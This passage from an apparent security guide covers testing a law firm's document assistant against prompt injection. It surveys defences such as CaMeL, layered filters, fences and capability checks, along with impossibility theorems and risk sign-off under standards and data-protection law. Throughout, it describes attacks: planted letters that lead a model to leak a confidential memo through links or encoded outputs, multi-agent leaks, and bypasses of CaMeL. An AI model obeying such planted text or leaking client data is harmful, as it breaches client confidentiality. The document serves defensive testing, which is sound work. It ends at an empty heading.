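| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads any documents | Change what goes into a call, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A model without tools reads each document separately and returns a restricted result, such as yes or no | Falsify the result for its own document |
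| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools, while another, without tools, reads untrusted text | Falsify the values that the reading model returns |
| Code then execute | The model writes a program that calls tools and other models | Change the content that the program handles |
| Context minimisation | The system removes the user's request before the model writes its answer | Influence the answer, because this design mainly protects against hostile requests from users |

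Map-reduce would work well for a question such as "Which letters mention a deadline?" It would prevent a planted letter from affecting how the model reads the memo. It is less suitable for a question that needs a free-form comparison of the letter and the memo.

#### How CaMeL works

CaMeL, short for Capabilities for Machine Learning, combines the dual-LLM and code-then-execute designs. Researchers at Google and ETH Zurich published it in 2025, and *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains clearly how it works. Suppose a lawyer asks the example assistant to email the other side and confirm the hearing date given in their letter.

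1. A planning model receives the lawyer's request but no documents. It writes a short program that finds the letter, extracts the date and drafts an email to the address in the case record.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and fetches the letter.
3. A second model, with no access to tools, reads the letter and returns the date.
4. The interpreter stores the date with labels for where it came from and who may read it. The planning model never receives the date itself.
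5. Before creating the draft, the interpreter applies a written policy to the tool, the recipient and the labels, and then allows or blocks the call.

A planted instruction in the letter could make the reading model return the wrong date. It couldn't add a search for the settlement memo, because the program was complete before any model read the letter. If the lawyer's own request had called for the memo, the memo's label would restrict it to lawyers on the case, and a suitable policy would block any email sending it to anyone else.

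CaMeL offers less protection when the lawyer only wants an answer. If she asks where settlement talks stand, a sensible program would give the memo and the letter to the reading model and display its summary. The letter could still distort that summary or add a link to it, so the firm would need to control links in the answer. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) lists manipulated output as one of three gaps in the design, along with its trust in the user's original request and possible leaks through side channels such as timing.

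#### What CaMeL costs

Ma and colleagues' adaptive attacks made almost no progress against CaMeL, but it completed far fewer of their 57 ordinary tasks.

| Model | Tasks completed without CaMeL | Tasks completed with CaMeL | Adaptive attack success with CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 66.7% | 26.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 77.2% | 52.6% | 1.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.2% | 28.1% | 0.3% |
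| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 89.5% | 38.6% | 0.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 70.2% | 40.4% | 0.5% |

Most firms would find these losses of 25 to 51 percentage points hard to accept, but all five models are small or inexpensive, and stronger ones lose less. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL on 112 professional tasks that needed several agents. CaMeL reduced the completion rate by an average of 21.6 points across five models, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

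Much of the difficulty arises because the planning model has to write code that handles a tool's results before it knows what they look like. Peters-Gill and colleagues therefore had to add a full description of each tool's output, and the law firm would have to do the same for its search and email tools. It should then measure how much this difficulty affects the results on its own questions, because many of them need no tool other than search.

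#### Testing the design

To test the separation, the tester can put canary strings in every document and check that none appear in anything the planning model received. To test the policies, the tester gives the interpreter a value restricted to the lawyers on a case and tries to send it to an outsider. Both are ordinary software tests that don't depend on clever attack wording.

The tester should also check that labels survive each step, including extraction and summarization. In *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026), about a quarter of the attacks of one kind got past two configurations of CaMeL, with one of them because the software lost the labels. None got past the strictest configuration. A sound design can still fail because of a programming error or a gap in the policy.

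Some checks can run before the program does. Nikolaou and colleagues convert each program into a map of its possible paths, then use a standard verification tool to test rules against it. One of their rules is

AG(call_send_direct_msg → recipient_trusted),

where AG means "at every point on every path". If any path sends a message to an untrusted recipient, the tool reports that path and the model tries to write a safer program. The method sometimes rejects safe programs, because it simplifies loops. Its guarantee covers only the rules that somebody has written down.

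### Switching layers on and off

A test with every safeguard on can't show how much each one contributes. If the filter stops 99 of 100 planted letters, at most one reaches the link remover, and the firm learns almost nothing about how well the link remover works. The tester needs to run the same attacks with different safeguards switched off.

Ramakrishnan and Balaji (2025), in *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks*, tested safeguards for RAG systems by running 847 attack cases on seven models, adding one safeguard at a time. They started with a filter on retrieved passages, then added prompt guardrails that marked documents as data, and finally added a check on the finished answer.

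| Safeguards switched on | Attack success rate | Harmless passages flagged | Ordinary performance kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.2% | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Filter | 41.0% | 8.2% | 97.1% |
| Filter and guardrails | 23.4% | 6.4% | 95.8% |
| Filter, guardrails and answer check | 8.7% | 5.7% | 94.3% |

The success rate of attacks that tried to extract data fell from 79.6% to 8.1%. The table suggests that each safeguard helped when added in that order. But it covers only four of the eight possible combinations of the three safeguards, so it doesn't show what the guardrails or the answer check would achieve alone, or whether the firm could drop the filter, and avoid its false alarms, without losing much protection.

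The benchmark has other limits. Its 847 cases are 200 templates and their variations, so they provide less evidence than 847 independent cases would. The set of attacks was fixed, and the models, which include GPT-4 and Claude 2.1, date from 2023. The paper also has an unfilled placeholder where the funder's name should be, which raises doubts about how carefully it was checked. A law firm can use the same method but shouldn't expect to get the same 8.7% result.

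For the example assistant, the tester could run the 68 outsider cases once with each of the eight on-off combinations of a filter, text marking and link removal. That takes 544 runs, or 2,720 if each case runs five times per combination. Five safeguards would have 32 combinations, but the tester could test only 12: all on, all off, each one alone, and each one missing from the full set. The tester should also run the legitimate requests with the same combinations, because a safeguard that adds little protection may still cause most of the wrong answers.

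### When layers multiply protection

People often justify stacking safeguards with multiplication. If two filters each miss 10% of attacks, the argument goes, only 1% will get past both. In general, though,

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses | first misses).

If two filters each miss 10% of attacks, the combined miss rate is 1% only if the second filter catches 90% of the attacks that the first one missed. If both filters miss exactly the same attacks, the combined rate is still 10%.

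Testing with each safeguard on and off can reveal how much they overlap in what they stop. Suppose 80 of 200 planted letters work with no safeguards, 20 work with only the filter on, and 20 work with only the text marking on. Each safeguard lets through a quarter of the 80, so if their failures were independent, 80 × ¼ × ¼ = 5 letters would get past both. If 15 work when both are on, the two safeguards mostly stop the same letters. An attacker who learns which 15 those are can send only letters of that kind, which neither safeguard will stop.

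Ramakrishnan and Balaji's figures don't show whether the safeguards fail independently. The filter cut successful attacks by 44%, the guardrails cut the remainder by 43%, and the answer check cut what was left by 63%. Each cut was measured on what the earlier safeguards had let through, so multiplying the surviving shares gives the final 8.7% whether or not the failures were independent. Their text does hint at overlap. It gives reductions of 62% to 67% from the guardrails for two kinds of attack, but once the filter was on, the guardrails reduced those attacks by only 43% to 50%. If the higher figures are for guardrails alone (the paper is unclear on this), the two safeguards were catching some of the same attacks.

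Safeguards that rely on a language model's judgement are likely to have overlapping weaknesses. Red Hat argues that wording which tricks the main model may also trick a second model guarding it. Ma and colleagues' three filters were all weakest on the same kind of task, although their study didn't test whether a single attack could get past all three.

Link removal's failures are more likely to be independent of a filter's, because link removal doesn't depend on how the letter is worded. But independence is a safer assumption for accidental failures than for attacks, because an attacker can look for one attack that gets past every safeguard. EchoLeak, for example, got past three quite different safeguards. Xu and colleagues recommend testing each control separately against an attacker who knows everything about it except its secrets. They found that few published defences had been tested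 against an attacker who knew how they worked.

Safeguards on individual agents can also fail when those agents exchange messages. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and planted an instruction in a database of job applicants. The coordinating agent copied text from the database into its message to a third agent, which treated the whole message as a trusted request and emailed the applicants' details to an outsider. Each agent kept untrusted text out of its own planning, but the system didn't track where text came from once it passed from one agent to another. When Peters-Gill and colleagues passed instructions and data between agents separately, none of the 949 attack cases they ran on each model succeeded.

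The law firm therefore needs to test each safeguard alone and then test the assembled system, especially where one component passes text to another. The most informative single test is probably to turn off the filter and text marking and replace the model with the script that always tries to leak. If the entitlement check and exit controls still block the leaks, a missed injection will be much less likely to expose a memo. If they don't, the firm should fix those controls rather than add another filter.

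## Whether planted instructions can be ruled out

If the entitlement check and exit controls hold against a script that always attempts a leak, the law firm can tolerate some misses by its filters. It would be simpler if the model never followed planted instructions. Engineers found a reliable fix for a similar weakness in databases, which raises the question of whether language models can be fixed too.

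### The comparison with SQL injection

David C answers that question in his NCSC article of December 2025. His argument has four steps:

1. In SQL injection, text that someone types into a form reaches the database as part of a command, and the database runs it.
2. Parameterised queries cure this because a database handles commands and data differently. The developer fixes the command in advance and leaves a slot for the typed text. If the law firm's case search looks up a client's name, whatever anyone types remains a name to look up.
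3. A language model has no such slot. It receives one run of text and predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Filters, training and marking all try to add a distinction that the underlying technology does not make.
4. Developers can therefore make prompt injection less likely and less harmful, but they may never eliminate it as they can SQL injection.

He concludes that if a system's security can't tolerate the remaining risk, it may not be a good use for a language model.

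The third step is the weakest, because a model that only predicts tokens might still learn to predict answers that ignore every instruction in a document. The step does show that nothing enforces this behaviour. A developer who uses a parameterised query knows how the database will treat text that nobody has typed yet, whereas one who uses a language model has to measure what happens and hope that the next document is similar. David C sometimes says that developers may never fully mitigate the problem and sometimes that they can't, but his argument better supports the claim that they may never do so.

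### Measuring the separation

How well models separate instructions from data is partly an empirical question. Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions from Data?*, proposed a formal measure. They treat a model g as having two inputs, one for instructions and one for data. For a task s, some data d and a short extra instruction x, called a probe, the separation score is

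sep(g) = average of D(g(s, x + d), g(s + x, d)).

The first output comes from putting the probe in the data and the second from putting it in the instructions. D measures how much the model's likely outputs differ between these two placements. A score of zero means the model behaves the same wherever the probe is, so it doesn't separate instructions from data at all.

Nobody can calculate this exactly for a real model, so Zverev and colleagues also devised a practical version. Each probe has a one-word answer that is unlikely to appear by chance. In one example, the task is to judge whether a statement is positive or negative, and the probe asks for the name of a group of crows. If the word "murder" appears in the output, the model has answered the probe. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 probes when they are in the instructions, and 20 of those 80 when they are in the data. It correctly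 left the other 60 of the 80 unanswered, so its score is 75%.

On a 9,160-case test of whether models ignore instructions ("probes") planted in data, nine models scored between 13% and 73%. GPT-4 scored 20.8%, but the best of several prompts explaining which text was data raised this to 95.3%. Even then, it answered about 400 probes it should have ignored. Fine-tuning seven smaller models raised their average from 37.5% to 95.5% but also made them less useful. They answered 50.0% of the probes they were supposed to answer, down from 67.8%.

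These models are old, and their low initial scores slightly understate their ability, because Zverev and colleagues put the data in the user's message and developers train models to do what users ask. The probes were also harmless questions that nobody had revised to get past the model, which is a more lasting limitation. Even a score of 100% would have all the weaknesses of a fixed test set described earlier.

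#### Building the distinction into the model

*ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up, changed the model itself. A language model converts each token into an embedding, and normally uses the same embedding wherever the token came from. ASIDE rotates the embeddings of all data tokens by 90 degrees, two numbers at a time. A pair such as (3, 4) becomes (−4, 3), which has a cosine similarity of zero with the original. The application decides which text is data, so an outsider can't undo the rotation through the wording of a letter.

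Separation scores rose by 12 to 44 percentage points across six models. The average attack success rate fell from 14.7% to 4.9% on one set of BIPIA cases, but only from 45% to 36% on another benchmark. The tests used fixed attacks on fairly small models.

One result suggests that separation is hard because a model can encode which text is data and still often follow instructions in it. In a version of Llama 3.1 with ASIDE, a simple classifier could perfectly distinguish instruction tokens from data tokens in the model's earliest layers, but one type of attack succeeded 41.3% of the time, compared with 43.3% without ASIDE.

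*LLMON* (2026) puts each instruction and piece of data in a labelled block and trains the model to carry out only the instruction that a separate command names. In tests with competing instructions but no attacker, the trained models did so in more than 83% of cases, which leaves a failure rate of up to 17%. A later study, *Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON* (2026), still describes ordinary models as having no built-in distinction between instructions and data.

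### What the impossibility theorems assume

Experiments can't show that perfect separation is impossible, because somebody might build a better model. Several theorems that appear to show it prove less than the titles of their papers suggest.

#### Judging text by its meaning

*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) studies filters that use the meaning of a text to decide whether it is acceptable. Its first theorem applies Rice's theorem, which implies that no procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether that program's behaviour is acceptable, unless the rule accepts everything or nothing. Since a prompt can contain a program, no filter can judge every prompt correctly.

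This theorem assumes a computer with unlimited memory, and Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't strictly apply to real machines. The law firm also doesn't need to judge every program, because it could reject letters that contain code.

Their second theorem covers texts of limited length and is more relevant. It makes these assumptions:

- The model can apply any reversible code to its output when told to.
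- The recipient may know how to reverse the code, and the filter doesn't know which code that is.
- The filter sees only the output.
- A coded version of a forbidden text is also forbidden.

If a model can encode its output, any harmless-looking text could contain forbidden content, so a consistent filter must allow everything or nothing. For example, a filter that searches outgoing links for confidential content could miss a settlement figure encoded in an ordinary-looking web address. Blocking all outside links avoids this problem because the rule doesn't depend on what a link means.

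Even a short list of approved outputs can leak information. Glukhov and colleagues describe an attack that uses two permitted outputs to extract a secret one bit at a time. Twenty bits are enough to identify any whole-pound sum up to £1 million, since 2^20 is 1,048,576. If a planted instruction could make the system choose between two standard emails 20 times, the choices could reveal the client's lowest offer. This attack would be difficult to carry out against the law firm, but any guarantee that the design prevents leaks has to account for it.

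#### Filters that are faster than the model

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) uses time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but take a long computation to open. An attacker could hide an instruction in one. A model that runs long enough could open the puzzle and follow the instruction, but a much faster filter couldn't tell the prompt from a harmless one.

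The proof assumes that secure time-lock puzzles exist, that the filter runs significantly faster than the model, and that the model is specially built to solve them. It therefore shows that filtering fails for some possible models, but not whether it fails for the one the law firm uses. Ball and colleagues accept that their model may be contrived, but point out that attacks that once seemed artificial have later caused real losses.

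They prove a similar result for filters on a model's output, where even a filter slower than the model can fail if harm is hard to recognise. They note that output filters are trivial to build when harm is easy to recognise, and ordinary software can easily recognise an outside link.

*The Defense Trilemma* (2026) proves that a defence that rewrites prompts before the model reads them can't make every output safe if it leaves safe prompts unchanged and gives similar prompts similar rewrites. The proof also assumes that prompts form a connected space, with no gaps between safe and unsafe ones. A filter that blocks one document and passes an almost identical one breaks the assumption about similar prompts, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

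#### Instructions and data in the same computation

Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026) present the theorem closest to David C's argument in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*. They require that changing how untrusted text is encoded, without changing its meaning, should never change decisions such as whether to use a tool. They argue that nobody can guarantee this when trusted and untrusted text go through the same internal computation, the decisions come out of that computation, and nothing beyond the attacker's control keeps the effects of the two kinds of text apart.

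Part of the proof concerns how well anyone could tell, from the model's internal numbers, whether they came from trusted text. If both kinds are equally common, the lowest possible error rate is

error = ½(1 − TV),

where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 if the two kinds of text produce identical distributions of numbers and 1 if the distributions don't overlap. A TV of 0.98 would mean an error rate of at least 1%. For the model's deeper layers, Pant and colleagues assume that the distributions overlap and don't prove it. The perfect classifier in the ASIDE study suggests that some designs may come close to breaking this assumption, although a perfect score on a finite sample doesn't prove that there is no overlap.

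The proof also relies on the fact that finite training can't certify a model's behaviour on infinitely many encodings. This is a good reason not to promise perfection, but it doesn't prove that a working attack exists against every model. The theorem therefore supports only the cautious version of David C's claim.

Pant and colleagues also list designs that the theorem doesn't cover, including those in which a mechanism outside the model decides whether to use a tool. The law firm's entitlement check and exit controls work this way.

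### Why a document store makes it harder

A proof about today's corpus would not cover documents added later. If 500 documents arrive on each of 250 working days, the firm will have added 125,000 untested documents by the end of the year. Some may contain new kinds of attack, and others may change which passages appear together in the context. The supplier may also replace the model, and results for the old model would not apply to the new one.

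Rewording makes planted instructions harder to rule out. A 15-word instruction with three suitable choices for each word has 3^15, or about 14 million, versions. Changing the language, word order or layout produces more, and the firm's test plan allows for at most 3,700 attempts.

More fundamentally, lawyers sometimes want the assistant to follow instructions in documents. A court order may require a filing by Friday, and a client's email may ask the firm to send her accountant a copy of a contract. An assistant with a perfect separation score would only describe these instructions, even if the lawyer had asked it to deal with them.

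In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) reject the division between instructions and data as the basis for a defence. In their example, an email requests a travel refund and says that the head of department has approved it. Whether the assistant should act depends on whether the approval is real. They argue informally that any fixed rule will accept some false claims or reject some true ones, because true and false claims can look identical.

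Their experiments support the practical side of this argument. They wrote 4,200 pairs of work emails that differed in one clause, with only one email in each pair claiming that somebody in authority had approved an action, such as an automatic reply. Two injection filters scored 0.43 and 0.59 at telling the versions apart, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect sorting scores 1. When the user had authorised only reading tasks, such as a summary, Llama 3.3 70B still replied to 54% of the emails that claimed authority. A version trained to resist recognisable injection attacks replied to 88%, so in this test the training made the assistant worse at staying within the user's request.

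The impossibility argument assumes that the assistant can't check the claim, but the law firm's software could look up the accountant in the case record or ask the lawyer to confirm. These checks work for facts the firm already has on file but help less with new ones, which are often the reason for the letter.

### The case for accepting a low success rate

The main developers don't claim that they can fully prevent prompt injection. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) compares it to online scams and calls it "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". At the launch of Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic said the problem was "far from" solved and that even a 1% attack success rate was a meaningful risk. It hopes for agents that can do valuable work without significant risk, a more modest aim than eliminating risk.

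*How Microsoft defends against indirect prompt injection attacks* (Microsoft, 2025) describes the risk as inherent in current language models. Microsoft's customer guidance, *Defend against indirect prompt injection attacks*, advises designers to treat attacks as inevitable. Google researchers helped design CaMeL, which limits what a model can do after an injection succeeds. Others at Google DeepMind showed that new attacks could still succeed against Gemini.

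Attack success rates have fallen since some of those statements. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that one class of direct attack succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 but less than 10% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. The company still planned to combine training against such attacks with layered safeguards and live monitoring.

Ruling out planted instructions completely may be the wrong standard. Law firms already rely on people who sometimes fall for phishing emails or send documents to the wrong address, and nobody asks for proof that a trainee will never make a mistake. OpenAI's stated goal is for users to trust an agent as they would a colleague who is careful about security. Suppose that 50 letters containing planted instructions reach the model each year, and each has a 0.1% chance of working. The chance of at least one success is then 1 − 0.999^50, or about 5% a year. The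 firm might reasonably accept that risk if the result would be a misleading summary, which a lawyer might notice. The risk of being caught also deters some attackers, such as an opposing solicitor who could lose their career if somebody found the planted text.

This is a good argument for accepting some harms, but I don't think it extends to the settlement memo. An anonymous emailer has no career at stake. People also mostly make mistakes independently, whereas a letter that fools one firm's assistant may fool the assistant at every firm using the same model. A low measured rate also covers only the attacks testers know about. GPT-5.1 was presumably just as vulnerable before OpenAI's automated attacker found the class of attack that beat it 95% of the time, but a test without that class would have missed the weakness.

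### Making a particular harm impossible

Microsoft distinguishes probabilistic defences, which make an attack less likely to succeed, from deterministic ones, which guarantee that a particular attack fails. It prefers deterministic defences where they are available, and says it designs its products so that a successful injection need not harm the customer. For example, after a researcher reported that Copilot could leak data through images, Microsoft blocked that route and looked for related ones. The model could still be fooled, but it could no longer leak data that way. EchoLeak shows that such a block stops only the routes it covers.

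Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, proves a more general guarantee. He compares the real system with an imaginary reference system that has the same plan and the same controls, but whose model never obeys untrusted text. A leak is a pair of possible secrets that the attacker can tell apart, such as a lowest offer of £400,000 and one of £450,000. The real system is "relatively secure" if

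leaks(real system) ⊆ leaks(reference system),

which means that planted instructions give the attacker no information that the reference system wouldn't also have given away.

A system can meet this standard even if its model follows an attacker's instructions. Dongol gives the example of an assistant whose user lets it send her calendar to anyone who requests a meeting. If a planted instruction makes it send the calendar, the attacker learns only what a meeting request would have revealed. If the instruction also extracts a private reset code, which the reference system would never send, the assistant fails the standard.

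Dongol's main theorem concerns a control he calls a fence. When the system first reads untrusted text, the fence permanently removes every tool that a planted instruction could use. Dongol gives a computer-checked proof that the system is then relatively secure, whatever the attacker writes. In the law firm's assistant, the fence would have to remove links and email before the model reads the other side's letter. If it removed them afterwards, the model could act on a planted instruction first.

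The theorem has conditions:

- Trusted software carries out a plan that was complete before anyone's untrusted text arrived.
- Each planted instruction causes a single tool call, and when the model obeys doesn't depend on the secrets or on how the controls respond.
- The attacker sees the content and order of messages but not their timing.

The proof doesn't cover systems with several agents, systems in which the model chooses every step, or a search tool that the attacker runs. It also doesn't show that the firm's software matches the mathematical description, so that still needs ordinary testing.

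The drawback of the fence is that the assistant can't draft a reply after reading the letter. Dongol points out that a system which blocks every action is trivially secure by his definition, so the firm has to test usefulness separately.

*CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026) offers a guarantee that leaves more tools available. Planted text can't add an action that changes something, such as sending an email or making a payment, and no such action can go to a recipient or destination that the user didn't state. No attack succeeded in 13,935 attempts on AgentDojo tasks. Software enforces the guarantee, which is stronger evidence than the test result because it doesn't rely on the model to recognise an attack.

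Strict enforcement by software is little use if the restrictions are wrong, and several earlier defences ask the agent's own model to write them. Progent is one such defence. On 15 open-weight models, most of them small, its model-written restrictions let attacks through on 14.

### Ruling out obedience and ruling out a harm

Testing can't prove that the assistant will never obey a planted instruction, because that claim covers every letter anyone might write, every combination of passages and every future model. Current designs can't guarantee it either, since even models built to distinguish data from instructions still follow some planted instructions. The law firm shouldn't make this claim or accept it from a supplier.

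The claim that the assistant cannot put corpus text into an outside link is much narrower. It can be true even when the model obeys the attacker, as long as software outside the model writes every link. The firm can review that software and test it with the script that always tries to leak.

The table applies this to the example assistant.

| Harm | What could rule it out | What would remain possible |
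|---|---|---|
| A user receives a passage they have no right to see | An entitlement check before every search, cache lookup and reuse of an old chat | A document has the wrong label, or the same fact appears in an unrestricted one |
| Text from the corpus leaves through a link or image | Ordinary code writes all links, and the interface loads nothing from outside | A lawyer follows bad advice in the answer and sends the text herself |
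| A draft email gains a recipient | Software accepts only recipients that the lawyer has named | An email to the right person contains a false or confidential statement |
| The answer about a case is false or incomplete | None of these controls, if the model reads the letter to write the answer | The lawyer relies on it |

False answers are the hardest harm to rule out because the letter is supposed to influence the answer. If a lawyer asks what the other side is offering, no control outside the model can generally detect whether the letter has informed the summary or distorted it. Even if the system processed each document separately, the letter could mislead the model about its contents or contain a lie. The firm can measure how often known attacks succeed and show the lawyer the original passages, but it can't promise that the answer is right.

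## The signed test report and the acceptance of residual risk

Even after thorough testing, somebody at the law firm has to decide whether its lawyers may use an assistant that could still mislead them or leak a document. The residual risk is what remains after the firm has applied and tested its safeguards. The risk owner, who has the authority to accept that risk for the firm, would probably be a partner. She won't have watched the tests and may not know what a reranker is, so her decision depends on what the tester writes down.

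### What the report should contain

A report that identifies the system only as "the assistant, November 2026" is nearly useless a few months later, because by then the supplier may have replaced the model and the firm may have changed the parser. The table lists what a reader needs to know about the example assistant.

| Part of the report | What it should record | What could go wrong without it |
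|---|---|---|
| System | Exact model version, developer instructions, parser, splitter, embedding model, reranker, safeguard settings and a dated snapshot of the index | Nobody can tell whether the lawyers are using the version that the tester attacked |
| Scope | Entry points, exit routes and user roles covered, and the reason for each exclusion | A reader assumes that the test covered scanned letters when it didn't |
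| Threat model | Who might attack, what they know and what they must not obtain | A test against strangers passes for a test against an opposing solicitor |
| Effort | Attempts, hours, attacking tools and the testers' experience | A clean result from one day's work looks as good as one from a month's |
| Results | For each harm, the successes, attempts, number of different planted letters and a 95% interval | A good average hides a bad leak rate |
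| Findings | Where each successful attack entered, what failed and what followed | The firm repairs the wrong component |
| Fixes and retests | What changed, and which tests the tester repeated afterwards | Old results seem to apply to the repaired version |
| Known gaps | Anything untested, and any way in which the copy differed from the live system | The risk owner accepts a risk that nobody mentioned |

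Attempts made before and after a repair test different versions of the assistant. Suppose the tester makes 3,700 attempts, finds two letters that extract a memo, and makes another 300 attempts after the firm fixes the problem. Reporting two leaks in 4,000 attempts would be misleading, because only the last 300 tested the version that lawyers will use.

The results also need clear labels. NIST's *New Report*, which introduces a publication on the statistics of AI benchmarks, warns that common ways of reporting results may rely on unstated assumptions, confuse different notions of performance or misjudge uncertainty. For example, labeling a leak rate per retrieved letter "leaks per question" would confuse two notions of performance.

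The wording of successful attacks belongs in a separate annex for the people who will repair and retest the system. The risk owner doesn't need the wording, but she does need to know what an attack could do, for example that an email from a stranger could make the system put a memo's contents into a link.

### The tester's signature and the risk owner's

The tester signs to confirm what they did and what they found, and the risk owner signs to accept the risk that remains. The tester doesn't decide whether to accept that risk, because they may know exactly how often a planted letter worked but have little idea what a leaked settlement figure would cost a client. The risk owner can judge that cost, but she relies on the tester's signature because she can't vouch for tests she didn't run.

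The head of IT may have chosen the assistant and want it to succeed, so a partner responsible for client confidentiality is a better risk owner. David C writes that risk owners need to know that prompt injection will remain a residual risk that no product can fully remove. A partner who signs believing that the new filter has solved the problem hasn't meaningfully accepted the risk.

The partner can accept a risk to the firm's money and reputation, but she can't waive a client's confidentiality. Most of the loss from a leaked memo would fall on the client, and a solicitor generally needs the client's consent to disclose confidential information. The firm may therefore have to tell clients how it uses the assistant and keep some of their papers out of it.

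#### Independence and pressure to pass

ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a European standard, recommends independent security testers with skills relevant to the AI system. A colleague who didn't build the assistant is more independent than its developer, and an outside company is usually more independent than either. But an outside company may want to please the project team if it hopes to win another contract, or have a reason to exaggerate the risks if it also sells filters.

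A project team that wants to launch on time can get a favourable test report without asking anyone to falsify a result. It can drop an awkward entry point from the scope, cut the human testing from 80 hours to 20, or argue afterwards that a doubtful success shouldn't count. It can also repeat a failed test until it gets a clean result. An assistant that leaks in 1% of independent trials has about a 37% chance of completing 100 trials without a leak. With three such runs, the chance that at least one is clean rises to about 75%. A report containing only the clean run would describe that run accurately but badly mislead the risk owner.

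Some simple rules make this harder:

- The firm and the tester agree on the scope and the definition of success before the first attempt.
- The tester lists every run, including abandoned ones.
- The tester's fee doesn't depend on the result.
- The risk owner receives the full report directly from the tester. The project team may correct factual errors and add its own comments, but it can't edit the findings.
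- The timetable includes time to repair the assistant and test it again, because a test that ends the day before launch puts everyone under pressure to find nothing.

### Statements the evidence can support

Much of the value of the tester's signature depends on the wording above it. The invented statements below all concern the example assistant.

| Supportable | Unsupportable | What the evidence leaves open |
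|---|---|---|
| "No leak in 300 trials of these kinds on this version" | "Secure against prompt injection" | An attacker may send a different kind of letter |
| "Two testers spent 80 hours and found no letter that extracted a memo" | "Attackers can't extract a memo" | Somebody else may have more skill or more time |
| "The entitlement check made the right decision for all 20 million pairs of users and documents on 16 November, judged by the case records" | "No user can see a document without the right to it" | The records may be wrong, or a cached answer may bypass the check |
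| "The interface loaded nothing from outside in any of the link and image formats listed" | "Data can't leave the system" | A draft email may carry the data instead |
| "The supplier reports that 0.2% of single attempts succeeded against this model" | "The assistant has an attack success rate of 0.2%" | The supplier used different software, documents and attacks |

The report should give the number of trials, the 95% upper limit and the number of different letters used, because repeated trials with the same few letters are weaker evidence.

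A tester can sometimes say more. For example, if a code review has confirmed that ordinary software writes every link, the tester can say that the model cannot put corpus text into an outside link. David C warns buyers about products that claim to "stop" prompt injection, and a risk owner should be just as wary of a report that makes the same claim.

### What standards and laws require

None of the standards or laws discussed here sets a maximum attack success rate. They require or recommend testing, risk assessment and monitoring, but leave the organisation to decide what rate is acceptable.

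#### Technical standards and guidance

ETSI published its baseline requirements as a technical specification, TS 104 223, in April 2025 and adopted them as a European Standard, EN 304 223, in December 2025. techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* traces the standard to guidelines from the NCSC and its US counterpart CISA, and to a UK government code of practice. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse the standard.

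The ETSI standard lists indirect prompt injection among the risks that set AI apart from ordinary software. It requires ("shall") an organisation that runs an AI system to test it before deployment. It only recommends ("should") independent testers, so a firm that uses its own staff can still meet the standard. A firm that both adapts and runs a system also takes on the developer's duties. No provision sets a maximum success rate for attacks. Organisations choose their controls partly by cost and in line with their own risk tolerance, and ETSI warns that a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems despite those controls.

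NIST has several relevant projects, most of them unfinished. *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* describes a plan to adapt NIST's general catalogue of security controls to AI. The project changed its name in October 2026, after an executive order required US agencies to use "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". One proposed overlay covers assistants built on language models, but the only outline on the project's page concerns predictive AI. NIST says that organisations may adopt whichever of the overlays' suggestions apply to them, so even a finished overlay wouldn't set a pass mark.

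NIST sought comments until 31 March 2026 on *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (NIST AI 800-2), a draft of voluntary practices. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) summarises the draft's three stages as choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. The law firm could follow these stages for its fixed test set, but they are less suited to human testers, whose work isn't automated. NIST (2026) also invited comments until 6 October on TEVV-Athlon, a draft evaluation framework, including from business decision-makers who use evaluation reports, a group that includes the risk owner.

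ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023, covers how an organisation manages AI. It requires the organisation to assess AI risks, decide how to treat them, and have designated managers approve the treatment plan and accept the residual risks. The managers' approval is similar to the risk owner's signature. A supplier's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate can't replace a test, because it covers the supplier's management system and doesn't show that a particular assistant resists planted instructions.

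#### Data protection law

The firm's documents contain personal data, so the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, applies. The UK has kept its own version. Article 32 requires security appropriate to the risk, taking into account the state of the art and the cost. The measures it lists include a process for regularly testing whether the organisation's safeguards work, which is hard to reconcile with a single test at launch. A signed report is useful evidence that the firm took the duty seriously, but a regulator could still decide that the firm's security was inadequate.

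Article 35 requires a data protection impact assessment before any processing that is likely to create a high risk for the people whose data is used. The article names large-scale use of health or criminal records as one such case, and a law firm's files may contain plenty of both. The assessment must describe the processing, judge whether it is necessary and proportionate, and set out the risks and the measures against them. The test report can supply much of the material on risks and measures. If a high risk would remain despite the measures, Article 36 requires the firm to consult the regulator before processing starts, so the partner can't accept such a risk on her own. The firm must also review the assessment when the risk changes, which fits well with sign-offs that expire.

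#### The EU AI Act

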